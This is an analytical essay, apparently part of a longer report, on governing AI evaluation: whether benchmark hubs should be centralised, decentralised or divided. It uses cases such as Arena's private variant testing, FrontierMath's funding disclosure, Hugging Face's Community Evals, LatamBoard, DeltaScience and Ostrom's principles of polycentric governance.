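Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Some serious risks arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally, so tests just before release come too late for them. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has started to move into this role, so it stands to benefit from the idea, but the argument is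 sound. A hub that receives finished models and returns scores couldn't do this work, though it could help embedded evaluators by giving them common tasks and a format for their records.

### Would new commitments create demand?

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

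The Call probably creates some demand for evaluators but very little for a common system, because each company can decide when testing is appropriate and choose its own evaluator, benchmark and threshold. The promise to share alerts is more useful for a hub, because companies would need to agree on what counts as a serious incident and how to describe it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed much stronger rules for the United States. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would give evaluators far more time than the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1.

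A government that could block training would have a strong reason to want common tests. If it stopped one company and let a rival continue, the first company would demand proof, perhaps in court, that both had faced the same standard. Identical scaffolds, spending limits and scoring rules would make the decision easier to defend. But the proposal isn't law, and Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Having an independent body host the tests would partly address that objection.

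In early December 2026 there was no sign of a public service that runs common tests on every leading model and that developers have to use. The nearest equivalents are NIST, which has begun to run hidden tests but can't make anyone take them, and the EU's AI Office, which has the legal power to evaluate models but no comparable public test programme. CEPA quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, as sceptical that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. Even if NIST or the AI Office had both the tests and the legal power, its authority would cover only its own market.

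## Should governance be centralised, decentralised or divided?

Dividing governance among bodies with separate jobs looks better than putting one body in charge of everything or letting every group make its own rules. The jobs are setting the standards, writing the test items, running the tests, publishing the scores and hearing appeals. A benchmark needs one set of rules for its scores to be comparable, but no single organisation knows enough to write good questions about every subject, language and profession.

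### The case for one body

People compare published scores even when they aren't comparable. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, OpenAI reported results for 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic has used all 500 since Claude 4. A model that solved 380 tasks, none of them among the 23 that OpenAI left out, would score 76.0% on the full set and 79.7% on the shorter one. A central body could set the same tasks, tools and number of trials for everyone, which is the main attraction of the single framework that Wohnig and colleagues propose. Even Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), which announces a decentralised system, says that the field lacks "a single source of truth".

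A central body would also give developers one place to dispute a score, and it could spread the cost of expensive tests over many users.

A popular evaluation body can also demand terms from developers that a little-read leaderboard mostly couldn't. The ranking site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) sets such terms in its April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. A developer that wants a public score before its model's release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Developers must also keep a launched model accessible for at least 30 days.

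### The case for many bodies

Centralising evaluation also gives anyone who wants to influence the scores a single target. Jensen and Reynolds (2025), in *Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, want benchmarking to be "free of both government and industry interests". They draw on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who thought voluntary associations protected American democracy. Jensen and Reynolds fear that if citizens leave AI testing to companies and agencies, people may hand over important decisions to systems they don't understand. They want American foundations to fund several benchmarking groups.

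Keeping government out completely would be difficult, and they don't quite propose it. They also want legislation that includes funding for non-profits and universities, and Jensen and Reynolds's proposed model includes public institutions alongside civil society and technical experts. The workable arrangement is probably for government to provide funding without controlling the scores. Foundations have their own views about AI too, so having several funders may matter more than having the right kind of funder.

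Reynolds's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* takes a more centralised view of security, proposing that the United States lead international work on validated benchmarks for military and other security uses. This is compatible with the earlier report if governments stick to tests that need their expertise and leave the rest to others.

Several evaluators can also catch one another's mistakes. If each of three evaluators independently has a 10% chance of getting a particular comparison wrong, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. However, if all three use the same faulty harness, they will be wrong together.

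The drawback is that a developer can quote whichever evaluator gave it the best score. If five evaluators test the same model and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. So having many evaluators mainly helps readers who see all the results.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two models' ratings determines the chance that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

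*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could use the site very differently from others. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Google tested 10, and academic labs tested none. A company could see how each variant scored and publish only one score. According to the paper's conference version, the model that came out of Meta's 27 tests entered the public ranking in second place.

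The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They used this position to secretly enter the same small model twice as an experiment. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error, which was roughly 20 points either way for each score. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that is allowed to discard the lower score can benefit from chance.

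The original paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the advantage. The figure is about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text, but about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box. Arena objected that the simulation behind these figures used an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

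The two sides were partly measuring different things. Arena's estimate is for identical models, whose scores differ only by chance. The best of 50 identical models will score about 2.25 standard errors too high on average, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. New votes remove this error. But suppose 27 variants really differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best will be about 40 points above the average variant, and new votes won't remove that advantage.

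Arena considers such a gain legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the winner may be the best model only for Arena's voters. As evidence, they trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge, not human voters, grades ArenaHard. The experiment therefore supports the worry about overfitting but does not show how far a real Arena rating would rise.

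They also disagreed about who received the data from these votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9%. The paper lists fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding them brings its total for open models to 38.6% and accounts for most of the difference from Arena's figure.

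Arena also denied any favouritism, since its policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could test variants. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response skipped the selective publication of scores, which he found the most interesting point in the paper. By April 2026 Arena had changed some of its rules:

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
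|---|---|
| Publish every private score | Developers get private results and may withdraw a model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at once | No fixed limit, if Arena has the capacity |
| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No such quota |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

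If Arena tested a model before release, it now also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with luck, but a company can still choose among many variants and hide the rest.

Arena has become a large business. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) put the annual run rate of its paid evaluation service at over $30 million in January. By June the company's annual revenue run rate was $100 million, and in October investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena presents itself as the neutral third party the world needs, but its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. These sources give no evidence that paying customers get better ratings,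 but a hub that earns money from the companies it ranks has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

The Arena case supports both sides. A single operator could change the rules for everyone at once, and partly did. But outsiders had to find the problem, which they did by combining Arena's published data with battles they collected from the site themselves.

### Who paid for FrontierMath?

A non-profit host can have conflicts of interest too. The research group Epoch AI recruited dozens of mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard unpublished problems, and announced it in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch disclosed this only in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

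Some of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, later acknowledged that the group should have been more open, but said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set, and had made only a verbal promise not to train on them.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the promise. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it was a different version of the model with less computing power, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating. Still, outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it kept the promise. A hub that accepts money from developers could avoid much of this problem by naming the funder before anyone writes a question and having someone else keep the hidden questions.

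### Two closures in 2025

Hugging Face retired the Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025. Its team thought the ranking was becoming obsolete and might encourage people to work on the wrong things. In July, Meta closed Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to their software and tracked the best published scores on thousands of benchmarks.

Closing an outdated leaderboard can be right, since an old ranking that still looks official may mislead people. But each service had a single owner that could end it, even though many people outside the two companies had contributed models or results. A hub should therefore publish its data and software under licences that let others continue the work, and store copies with another organisation.

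Small hosts are no safer than large ones. A developer of the planning benchmark ACPBench commented under Hugging Face's 2026 announcement that many valuable benchmarks fade away because their creators can't afford to maintain a leaderboard. A large platform can solve this problem for hundreds of small teams, as long as it stays open.

### Community Evals

Hugging Face's next system, Community Evals, began in February 2026 and has no central team that tests every model. A model's scores stay with its files, and a benchmark's leaderboard stays with its dataset.

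The benchmark's author adds a file, in the format of the Inspect harness, that describes how to run the test. Anyone with a result can then submit it as a pull request, which is a proposed change to somebody else's files that the owner may accept or reject. While the request is open, the score appears on the model's page labelled "community". The benchmark's leaderboard automatically collects scores from all models. Git, which stores the files, keeps a history of the changes.

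Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* requires only the benchmark, the task and the score, and a link to the source is optional. The strongest protection against false scores is the "verified" badge, which shows that the test ran on Hugging Face's own machines with Inspect. For other scores, readers have to rely on the source, if there is one, and on other users to notice mistakes. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) overstates when it describes the submissions as reproducible, because a score can be submitted without settings or logs.

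Hugging Face admits that the badge doesn't rule out contamination. EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* explains that the Evaluation Cards site uses "verified" differently, giving the mark to developers or evaluators that send results through their organisation's account. A company's score for its own model could therefore be "verified" there without any check of the test itself.

The most serious weakness is that a model's owner can close requests and hide results. If three outside groups measure 60%, 61% and 62% and the developer reports 70%, the developer could hide the three lower scores from its page. A second archive, Every Eval Ever, helps because it keeps conflicting results side by side and its maintainers don't answer to the developer. Before the EvalEval Coalition's converter copies a record to Hugging Face, it compares each score with those already on the model's page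 or in open requests and flags any conflict. The copy includes a link to the full version.

Community Evals is only partly decentralised. Users report the scores, but Hugging Face decides which benchmarks to admit and supplies the machines used for the verified badge. It could also close the service, as it closed the Open LLM Leaderboard.

### Does one popular suite narrow research?

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied how researchers used datasets between 2015 and 2020. In most areas of machine learning, researchers concentrated on fewer datasets over time. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. The study's data came from Papers with Code, so Meta's closure of the site made the study harder to repeat.

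This happened without a central hub, so decentralised governance doesn't guarantee variety. Researchers want to compare their work with earlier papers, and reviewers expect familiar tests. A shared benchmark can also speed up progress, as ImageNet did for image recognition.

A hub could make the concentration worse by admitting only a few benchmarks. Community Evals started with a shortlist of four benchmarks. The coalition's converter handles MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, although Hugging Face's announcement uses GSM8K as an example of a nearly solved test. People will probably keep publishing GSM8K scores if that is much easier than publishing scores on a new benchmark.

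In *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry*, a paper from an MLCommons working group, von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025) warn that computer makers may similarly tune hardware for standard suites and neglect newer problems. They want a varied set of benchmarks, including ones for the modest computers that most university researchers use, and training for scientists who want to write their own. Common software makes it easier to offer that variety, but people are more likely to overlook it when results are reduced to a single headline score.

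### LatamBoard's regional hub

Local knowledge is a strong reason to let many groups write tests, because some errors would go unnoticed without local ones. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) proposes LatamBoard, a shared site for Latin American benchmarks. In the paper's example, an image model trained on European and North American farms may look competent but misidentify the pests on a Colombian coffee crop. A legal model trained mainly on American cases may miss the structure of an Argentine court filing.

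LatamBoard gives each benchmark an address that specifies the task, the field and the variety of language. For instance, "/extract/medical/es-CL" means extracting information from medical texts in Chilean Spanish. The same test can measure a single model, a larger workflow or an agent. So LatamBoard is itself a hub with common rules, but for one region.

The main obstacle is the shortage of people who can write a benchmark. The work takes knowledge of the subject, machine learning, statistics and software operations, and very few people have all four. A doctor, for example, knows the right answer but may not be able to turn it into a reliable test. More money and computers won't help if subject experts still can't contribute, so Daniel and colleagues want technology that handles the machine learning, statistics and software operations for them. They don't claim to have it yet, and they leave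 open who would maintain the benchmarks and pay for the computing.

The plan for public institutions and companies to share each LatamBoard benchmark is more doubtful. Institutions would use it to check AI systems before buying them, and companies would use it to improve their systems. But a company that tunes its prompts on the questions buyers use will get an inflated score, so LatamBoard would need a separate hidden set for public buyers.

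### DeltaScience's three layers

The clearest example of divided governance is a benchmark of 65 private scientific tasks that the DeltaScience Team's *DeltaScience* (2026) describes. Three layers share the work:

| Layer | What it does | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaScience Benchmark | Sets the scientific standards, admits tasks and publishes releases | Sell tasks or pay prizes |
| Playground | Collects tasks, runs competitions and rewards authors | Admit tasks that don't meet the Benchmark's standards |
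| Bohrium | Supplies the computers and sealed environments | Take part in admission decisions |

The rules address conflicts of interest. Playground may want to reward as many authors as possible, so it shouldn't decide which tasks are good enough. Bohrium might benefit from tasks that need a lot of computing, so it doesn't choose the tasks either.

The layers are separate, but most of the people working in them share an employer. DP Technology, the company behind Bohrium, employs 13 of the 20 listed task authors and reviewers, all nine people in the infrastructure group and four of the six advisers and leaders. One person both writes tasks and works on the infrastructure. None of the first 11 systems tested uses a DP Technology model, so the company has no obvious favourite among them. But real separation would also require different employers or outside members with a vote.

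Whoever sets the standards has a lot of power, even if somebody else runs the tests. *DeltaScience* counts every timeout, refusal and software error as zero, which gives GLM 5.3 a score of 23.9 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a score of 32.3. If only the runs that finished properly count, GLM 5.3 scores 35.6 and DeepSeek 35.3. The rule is reasonable, because a scientist can't wait forever for an answer, but another committee could reasonably have excluded the failed runs, which would have put GLM 5.3 slightly ahead.

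### Ostrom's overlapping authorities

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found communities that had managed these resources successfully for centuries under their own rules. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin such resources unless a government controlled them or private owners divided them up. Ostrom called governance "polycentric" when several overlapping authorities share the work and no single centre controls everything.

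*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's ideas to AI and counts benchmarks among the shared resources. Copying a benchmark doesn't use it up, but the labour available to check and host it is limited. Secret test questions fit the theory even better, since they lose some value each time a developer's server receives them.

Ostrom found eight features that lasting institutions tend to share. For an evaluation hub, they could mean the following:

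| Ostrom's principle | Possible rule for a hub |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | State who may submit tests and who may vote |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Ask large users to contribute more money or work |
| Collective choice | Let evaluators, developers and users help to change the rules |
| Monitoring | Make auditors answer to the members |
| Graduated penalties | Start with a warning and remove repeat offenders |
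| Quick, cheap dispute resolution | Hear objections within weeks |
| The right to organise | Governments accept the hub's right to make its own rules |
| Nested layers | Let regional and specialist hubs run their own tests under a few common rules |

Arena lacks collective choice, since users can suggest changes but the company decides. Community Evals lacks graduated penalties and a neutral way to resolve disputes. LatamBoard could be one of the nested layers if a wider network existed.

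The analogy is limited because the villagers in Ostrom's studies depended on the same water or fish for generations and could watch each other, while AI companies compete around the world and often can't see what their rivals do. Garrido-Merchán also classifies institutions without testing whether polycentric benchmarks produce more accurate scores, so the eight principles are best used as a checklist for designing a hub.

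### One body or many for each job?

Each benchmark needs a single authority to set its standards, because a choice about task subsets or timeouts can change a score by several points and even reverse a ranking, as the SWE-bench and DeltaScience examples show. Different benchmarks can have different authorities, but all of them could follow a short common rulebook on matters such as disclosing funders and recording settings.

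Many people should write the items, because a central office can't supply the judgement of a Chilean doctor or a fusion physicist. A smaller group still has to check the items before admitting them, and its members shouldn't be the people who earn prizes for getting items accepted.

At least two independent operators should run the tests. Epoch's later test of o3 gave the public a score for the model they could use. A second operator can also continue testing if the first closes. Many more operators can run public tests, but secret tests should stay at a few sites. The operators should use the same standards but, where possible, different machines and funders.

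For publication, readers need one index of all results, and nobody with a stake in a score should be able to remove it. Arena falls short because it lets developers withhold results from private tests, and Community Evals does because it lets them hide public results. Private testing during development may be harmless if the index at least shows how many variants a company tried. A developer who disagrees with a published score should be able to attach a reply or a new run, but not delete the original.

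Of the governance jobs, handling appeals is the one we have the least evidence about. Researchers at Cohere first contacted Arena about unequal treatment in November 2024, and the two sides were still disputing basic facts in public after the paper appeared the following spring. MLPerf settles objections within about four weeks, but competitors judge them. A small panel whose members neither run the tests nor sell models would probably be fairer. The panel could have one person from each side check the logs. It could also order a new run if necessary, and publish its reasons. One panel could serve many benchmarks, because most would seldom need it.
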